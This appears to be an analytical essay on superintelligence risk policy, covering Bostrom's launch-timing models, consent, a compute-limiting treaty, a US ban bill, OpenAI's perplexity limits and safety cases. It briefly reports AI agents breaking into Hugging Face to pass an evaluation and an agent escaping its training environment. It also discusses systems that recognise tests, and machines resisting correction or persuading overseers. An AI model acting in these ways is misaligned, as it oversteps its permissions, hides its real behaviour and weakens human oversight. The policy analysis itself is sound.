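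The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI and found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other directly, compared with 37% on AI's effect on jobs and 26% on its effect on relationships. The main division was between "design" and "emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as a product that its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose abilities and failures exceed human foresight. Wiener and the "man in the street" he was answering in 1960 disagreed over much the same question.

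The study is a limited guide to public opinion because podcast guests are mostly experts. Its method also analyses the reasons people give, not their suspicions about one another's motives, so it would miss much of what people argued about after Coxon's resignation. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts may turn into conflicts of identity. The November statement could encourage this by making one company's character the issue, or discourage it because Soares and Verdon both signed.

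## Whether the benefits could justify the risk

A person could accept every warning about ASI and still want it built if the benefits were large enough. In 2003, Bostrom asked whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. This startled readers who knew him for his work on existential risk.

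### Surgery and Russian roulette

Yampolskiy, Russell and others have compared building ASI to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who might have only months to live. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds ASI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars.

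This is true of each individual, but humanity is not a dying patient, because new people replace those who die. A failed operation also kills only the person who agreed to it, while a failed launch could kill everyone, including people who would have refused, and prevent anyone from being born afterwards.

Bostrom avoids part of this difficulty by taking a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

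### The launch rule

In the simplest version of his argument, people either launch ASI immediately or never launch it. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without ASI and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. If the death rate stays constant at m, people live for another 1/m years on average. Never launching therefore gives each person q0/m0 quality-adjusted years on average, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching gives more if

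x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so m0 is 1/40. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average, so m1 would be 1/1,400. With no change in the quality of life, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If ASI raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be about 67%.

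Many people will find 97% absurd. In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader points out that the same arithmetic would approve killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. A reply says the rule shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the rule gives little guidance on what anyone should do.

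Another reader objects that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude. This omission matters for irreparable harm because a permanent dictatorship would count as a success under the rule if its subjects lived long enough. Even if their lives were only half as good as people's lives today, the rule would allow a 94% risk of extinction to reach that future.

### When to launch

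People could also wait while researchers make ASI safer. Some people alive now would die during the wait, but the rest would face a safer launch.

A simplified calculation, which ignores the value of life before the launch, shows how this works. Suppose people die at a rate m per year, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate r per year from a starting value p₀. The chance that a person both lives until a launch at time t and survives it is

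e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

This is highest when the risk has fallen to

m/(m + r).

If 2.5% of people die each year and safety progress cuts the risk by 20% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.225, or about 11%. Starting from 20%, that takes roughly three years. At the start, waiting lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points a year, while deaths during the wait lower the chance of benefiting by only about 2. At 11%, both rates are about 2.2 points a year, so there is no reason to wait longer.

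Bostrom's tables have no entry for 20% annual progress, but the full formula in his appendix gives a wait of 3.2 years and a risk at launch of about 10%. For the same starting risk, the tables give 8.1 months if safety improves by 10% a year and 2.6 years if it improves by 50%. The simplified calculation gives about five months and 2.5 years, so it is a reasonable approximation. (The tables contain at least one error. A reader who reran the model found that a wait listed as 14.3 years should be about 31.4, and the formula confirms this.)

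The best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. Starting from a 50% risk, if safety improves by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because a year's delay removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die. At 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 90%, it is only 1.7 years, because the risk soon becomes too small for further delay to help much.

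### Impatience, better lives and caution

These results are based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% a year, which reduces the value of a successful launch far more than the value of the next few decades. By his formula, the 97% limit in the choice between launching now and never launching would then fall to about 44%, so the higher limit depends on people valuing the distant future almost as much as the near future.

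He then supposes that life after ASI would be twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But no improvement is large enough to make an immediate launch best in every case, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Finally, Bostrom accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he values each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using a figure from health economics.

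| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Discounting, and life twice as good | The same, with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% a year | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 20%, 10% a year | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | at once | 1.1 years |
| 20%, 50% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, 1% a year | at once | 29.1 years | at once | 4.4 years |
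| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

Most of the waits are short, but the risks at launch are high. In the last column, people who start with a 50% risk of killing everyone and make 10% progress a year launch when the risk is 20.6%. If they make only 1% progress a year, they launch when it is 47.9%.

The allowance for caution is also modest. Without discounting, it implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years of life. Some people would take that bet, but probably not most parents of young children.

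### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once an AGI system is ready to use, followed by diminishing returns. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the system, they can examine it directly and use it for safety research.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for one year, and 5% a year for the next five. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves it. At a steady 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years. If this is right, time spent before AGI reduces the risk much less than time spent just after it. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause before full deployment.

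The model's results depend heavily on those rates, however, and the rates are assumptions. Researchers would learn less from a system that recognised their tests and behaved well until it was free. An undeployed system can also do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In another version of the model, Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even when the decision to launch takes the test results into account, the average risk at launch ranges from about 4% to 21% across his eight scenarios.

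The advice also works only if the developer can stop. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, which would leave it little time for a pause. If developers hurried towards AGI and then found that they could not pause, they would have given up the safety progress they could have made on the way without getting the faster progress expected during a pause. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers.

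### Wealth compared with longer life

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

How long a society should run a risky AI depends partly on how quickly extra income loses its value. In an illustrative calculation, a planner weighs an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year against a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and a 1% rise in today's income adds 0.01 units. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 units. That takes 40 years, with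 a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If extra income loses its value faster, so that a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%.

People who are already comfortable therefore have little reason to risk extinction for more money. Jones found that much higher risks become tolerable if the AI also reduces death rates. This suggests that Bostrom's case depends mostly on AI lengthening lives, since faster growth alone would not justify anything like the risks in his tables, at least for people in rich countries.

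### Who would get the benefits

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the simplified calculation, with the same 20% starting risk and 20% yearly progress, someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 0.5% chance should want to wait more than ten years. Poor people may also have more to gain from a world with superintelligence and less to lose in the present one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

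He considers the opposing view that a life is full after about seventy years, so that further years add little. This would favour a later launch, because the young would have the most to lose. He rejects it, partly on the grounds that illness and loneliness may be the only reasons people tire of old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

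But an early launch helps the poor and the sick only if they receive the treatments. The model assumes that everyone would live longer, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside the paper's scope. If only one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years and the others stayed at 40, average remaining life would be 53.6 years, and the launch rule would still allow a 25% risk of extinction. The other ninety-nine would face that risk without gaining any years. The argument from fairness therefore depends on a credible promise to share the benefits, and the people making that promise might by then be too powerful for anyone to hold them to it.

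Ordinary medicine could also extend lives without ASI. In the scenario where AGI is already available and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances had already reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. A reader complains that he treats such progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. This seems a significant omission, because his argument rests on the daily death toll.

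### The interests of future people

Bostrom's earlier work supports much more patience. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live, and by his account it shows that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose a successful launch would give humanity ten million good years. A hundred-year delay would remove a hundred-thousandth of that future. If waiting brought no other dangers, a reduction in extinction risk of 0.001 percentage points would justify it.

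Waiting brings other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which an aligned ASI might help to prevent. But ordinary deaths do not end humanity's future, so the relevant danger here is that civilisation will be destroyed during the wait. If that danger were 0.1% a year, using it in place of the 2.5% death rate in the simplified calculation would extend the wait from three years to about eighteen and reduce the risk at launch from 11% to 0.5%.

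Giving future generations even partial weight makes a difference. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. People could still expect to live for about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. No case in the original table still called for an immediate launch, and every wait was at least four years.

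When readers objected to the narrow perspective, Bostrom replied that he was not claiming it was correct or endorsing it overall. He called it one element of a more complex view and said philosophers could usefully examine it by itself. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but they can give those people little weight and still care whether anyone lives then. A politician who learned that no more children would ever be born would presumably call it a disaster, even if everyone now alive would have a happy life.

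### Consent

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the conclusions of Bostrom's paper reckless. He thinks Bostrom can disown them too easily by saying that they merely follow from a perspective he does not endorse. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later paper that may never appear. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also calls surgery the "appropriate" comparison without repeating that this holds only from one perspective. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

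Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to a thousand. This is a guess, and someone with a terminal illness might decide differently. Many people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as grandchildren or a world they can recognise. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out, but this leaves out concern for unborn grandchildren.

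Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Häggström considers excessive, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient however good the odds are. Bostrom replied to a similar objection from a reader that a patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the options can inform a choice whoever makes it. He added that the people who actually decide about AI will probably not use the most legitimate process.

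Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who will die waiting for a cure. But failing to develop a treatment in time is usually a lesser wrong than killing someone who never agreed to be put at risk. A company that launched ASI at an 11% risk would impose that risk on about eight billion people, and Bostrom's calculation does not give it the authority to do so.

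## Conditions proposed for building superintelligence

No American law forbids a company to build ASI, however much risk that would impose on everyone else. Since October 2025, several groups have proposed conditions that developers would have to meet first. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition until scientists and the public are satisfied. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, drafted a treaty that would limit AI training in every country. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, outlines a permanent American ban. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed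 limits that AI companies would agree on among themselves.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | Who judges | Means of checking | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Scientists and the public | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public buy-in |
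| Draft treaty | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored groups of chips | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²² | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | The ability to build ASI safely |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ASI, and for a time other advanced AI | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | A new federal agency | Monitoring of frontier systems by the agency | For ASI, nothing; for other AI, a working regulator with clear rules |
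| OpenAI's proposal | Progress past successive levels of capability | Not set; perplexity suggested as a measure | Not specified | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | None | Companies, their boards and auditors | Internal and external audits | Not applicable |

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists must broadly agree that the development of superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". The Statement doesn't specify which scientists would count, how many would have to agree, or who would announce the agreement.

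The words "will be done" seem to require some way of making every developer use a safe method. Scientists might agree that such a method exists but still expect some companies to skip it to save money, in which case they could not say that ASI will be built safely. The word "controllably" rules out even a benevolent machine government if nobody could remove it.

A government could use a survey to test for consensus, for example by requiring nine in ten AI researchers to put the chance of an irreparable disaster below one in a thousand. Researchers are far from that consensus, since the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%. Requiring unanimity would give any researcher a veto, while requiring only a bare majority would allow a launch that nearly half the field opposed.

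Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors assess published research, and its member governments approve its summaries line by line. A similar panel on artificial superintelligence would have far less to assess, because nobody has ever observed such a system. Many of the best-informed people also work for companies that want to build one.

Public opinion is easier to measure, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Hardin's announcement of the Statement reports an American poll in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". In the same poll, 73% supported "robust regulation" and only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". These are the institute's summaries of the answers, not the questions. Max Tegmark, its president, concluded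 that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who want a regulated race or have no opinion.

The poll is decent evidence that public buy-in is missing in the United States, but it is less help in deciding what would count as buy-in. Americans are a small share of the people at risk. AI can also shift political opinions within minutes, so a company could use its own system to argue for that system's release. A referendum after a long public debate would be better evidence than a poll, though no institution could hold one for the whole world.

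Russell, who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. He says it is not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. He is right that the prohibition has conditions, but nobody yet knows how to meet them, so for now it would work like a ban.

### A treaty limiting computing power

Scher and colleagues try to show how such a prohibition could work in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council, which other powerful states might join. The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs without restriction.

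Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally repeat it under this limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Governments would verify compliance with the treaty by tracking AI chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored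 facility. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, while engineers would try to develop tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is being used.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden group of that size would therefore pose little threat to the treaty, at least at first.

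The danger grows as algorithms improve. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years. A thousand hidden H100s would need more than six years to train it today, but about five months by then.

For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research that brings ASI closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The research restrictions are the weakest part of the plan, because someone can devise a better algorithm without the large buildings or electricity use that inspectors could detect. However, researchers usually have to test an idea at scale to find out whether it works, and the limits on chips would make such tests harder.

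The restrictions would last until people could build ASI safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will doesn't exist. So they include a staged version that begins with smaller measures.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also proposed a temporary pause in other advanced AI development.

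Their summary of the Act defines ASI in two ways. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much closer to AGI than to what most writers mean by ASI. A court might decide that it already covers some models on sale, since they do as well as people at many kinds of written work. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This addresses the danger directly, so it could apply to a system with a narrower range of abilities. But until a system tried to overthrow the government, a regulator would struggle to prove that it could.

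The pause on other advanced AI would end once a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This would give AI companies a reason to want the agency running quickly, but opponents of AI could prolong the pause by obstructing it. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any ASI, though it might be too late to destroy a system that fitted Bostrom's definition. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

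Unlike the Statement, the Act has no condition for lifting the ban on ASI. Even if scientists all agreed that ASI was safe and voters wanted it, the ban would stand until Congress changed the law. Congress can change any law, but this leaves the decision to politicians rather than a panel of scientists. The Act has not passed, and when it was announced, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear.

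### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Companies could loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

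Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since by OpenAI's account the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models in response to an agent's escape from a training environment in September. But the pause was voluntary, so the company could resume work whenever it liked.

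The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for it a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors, and that developers' other techniques largely harness the intelligence this produces. To measure perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each fragment that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, up to the Nth fragment, then

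perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose the model gives three successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative abilities will appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be. He expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore wants developers to stop at a shared limit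 until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

Unlike the treaty's limit on operations, a perplexity limit would not become looser each time someone found a more efficient way to do this stage of training. If a better algorithm lets a company train a stronger model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity usually falls. However, inspectors need access to the model to measure perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside.

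Perplexity is also awkward to compare across companies, because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single fragment and has a perplexity of 16 on it. The other splits it in two, gives each half a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word no better. Developers could avoid this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same test text, which they would have to keep secret so that no one could train on it.

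A more basic difficulty is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit at roughly GPT-4's level would thus have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

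In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow AI progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if companies could improve their models only in the later stages and put all their effort there.

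### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thinks perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic's reply raises two problems: a limit on the first stage of training would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

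The push towards reinforcement learning seems the more serious problem. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. A limit that slowed training on prediction but not reinforcement learning could make models less capable than they would otherwise have been, but harder to trust. Progress could also jump when the limit was raised, if companies had found better training methods in the meantime.

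Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game a perplexity limit. For example, a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They think a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI, and would work best as one of several measures.

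One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) admit that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies free to do safety research, but they would rather include some harmless work than let companies relabel dangerous work.

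Someone would need to check compliance with any of these limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research its AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is more specific than anything Altman and Brockman suggest. It would be more reassuring still if the evaluators had a legal right to that access, because a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily.

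### Safety cases

A company that had to prove its safeguards sufficient would probably write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain requires operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases, a rule it introduced after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to work out what could go wrong and show why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more demanding than following a checklist. Pachocki wants AI developers to "red-team" their safety cases by assigning people to look for flaws in the argument.

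Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** The system might be able to cause one, but the surrounding safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause one but would not.
- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge that the system is safe.

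A developer would normally defend a weak model by arguing that it is unable to cause serious harm, but this inability argument is hardly available for ASI, which is dangerous because of what it can do. A control argument would have to show that the safeguards would hold against an opponent far more intelligent than the people who designed them. Strict isolation might help, but an ASI would be useless if nobody could talk to it, and it might persuade or bribe anyone who did. Deference to advisers would still require somebody to write a convincing safety case for the advisers themselves.

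That leaves trustworthiness as the main argument for giving an ASI real freedom to act, and testing alone could not establish it. If a system has an independent chance p of causing a disaster on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand safe tasks would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 0.3% per task. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million safe tasks. Even those would prove little if the ASI recognised the tests, or if none of them gave it a real opportunity to take over, which nobody could safely arrange.

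A safety case for ASI would need evidence of how the machine reached its decisions and some reason to believe that its goals would stay the same once it was more powerful than its makers. It would have to cover every copy of the machine and any successors it helped to build. It would also have to address how the owners might use the ASI, because a perfectly obedient one could make a dictator impossible to remove. Developers cannot yet meet most of these requirements for current models.

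Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI company would have billions of dollars at stake in a similar assumption. Larsen and colleagues similarly describe a promise to write a viable safety case as easier to game than a perplexity limit. Safety cases work only if the people reading them are independent, understand them, and can refuse permission.

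### What kind of superintelligence, and for whom

A proof of safety is of limited use without some idea of how the machine should behave. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom proposed making friendliness towards people its top goal. He thought a machine that started with this goal would keep it, for the same reason that the paperclip maker would keep its own. In his view, all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He warned that developers might instead build a machine to serve a small group, such as themselves. If the benefits were vast, he thought, exactly how they were divided would matter less than whether everyone got some.

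These conditions are hard to reconcile with the Statement's demand for control. A machine that protected its friendly goal would also protect any mistake in how its makers had defined "friendly". If the definition were slightly wrong, they would probably want to fix it, and the machine would have a reason to stop them. Most later proposals have given more weight to people's ability to correct or switch off a system, which was not one of Bostrom's main conditions.

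In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn describe the directions in which policy should move, but they set no threshold for when anyone may build ASI. They want good safety techniques that developers use, and enough international stability to prevent a disastrous failure of coordination. They also want to avoid mistreating digital minds, if such minds can suffer, and to have decisions made by people with a broad sense of responsibility.

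Two of their aims are directly relevant to the argument over bans. The first is that everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence should share in the benefits, partly as compensation for the risk that others imposed on them. This would make a launch fairer, but compensating people for a risk doesn't mean they consented to it, and nobody can compensate the victims of a failed launch. The second aim is reasonably fast progress, so they would see an indefinite ban as having a drawback even if it made people safer.

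### The case against a ban

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the terms of the 29 September accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supports building data centres quickly. Trump has told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord's name does not mean that it deals specifically with ASI.

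Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests that a treaty led by the United States and China is a long way off.

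Opponents of a ban often begin by arguing that if cautious countries stop and others don't, the least cautious developer may be the first to build ASI. Scher and colleagues accept this. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. The objection applies more strongly to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than to the treaty, because the Act would bind Americans immediately and leave the rest of the world to later negotiations. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to slow other countries in the meantime. A delay of a few months could still be worthwhile if researchers used it well, but it would not amount to a ban on ASI.

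Secret projects are a harder problem, because a government might be the one cheating. It could hide a data centre on a military base or claim that its chips were doing something else. But a large project needs a great deal of electricity and many skilled people, any of whom might talk. Verification also doesn't have to catch everything, as long as the projects it misses are small and slow enough for honest countries to notice and respond in time. That seems achievable while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, but it gets harder each year as algorithms improve and chips spread, which is why Scher and colleagues want an agreement soon.

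The treaty would allow the coalition to use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a project outside its control. But a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret ASI project could start the kind of war that rivalry over ASI could already cause. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, though probably not in countries that refused to join.

A long ban would also delay cures and other benefits, and Bostrom reckons people would die waiting for them. The Statement's supporters reply that controllable AI tools built for particular problems in health, energy and education can provide most of what people want. This is partly convincing. Some specialised scientific models take far less computing power than a general one, and the treaty would leave existing systems in use. But the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were general systems, and no one could have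 trained them under a limit of 10²⁴ operations without enormously better algorithms. Supporters of a strict limit should admit that it would delay some discoveries, and argue that these can wait.

The remaining objection is that a ban could concentrate power, which is one of the harms it is meant to prevent. Officials would gain authority to track chips, inspect companies and question researchers. Governments could abuse those powers, and large companies might welcome rules that kept out new competitors. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some routes to authoritarianism, but think the present course creates more. They may well be right, since a race could leave ASI in the hands of a single company or president.

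Their design still gives most of the authority to two governments. The United States and China would each independently verify the other's compliance, which is a sensible protection as long as they distrust each other. It would protect everyone else much less if the two agreed to exempt only themselves from the restrictions.
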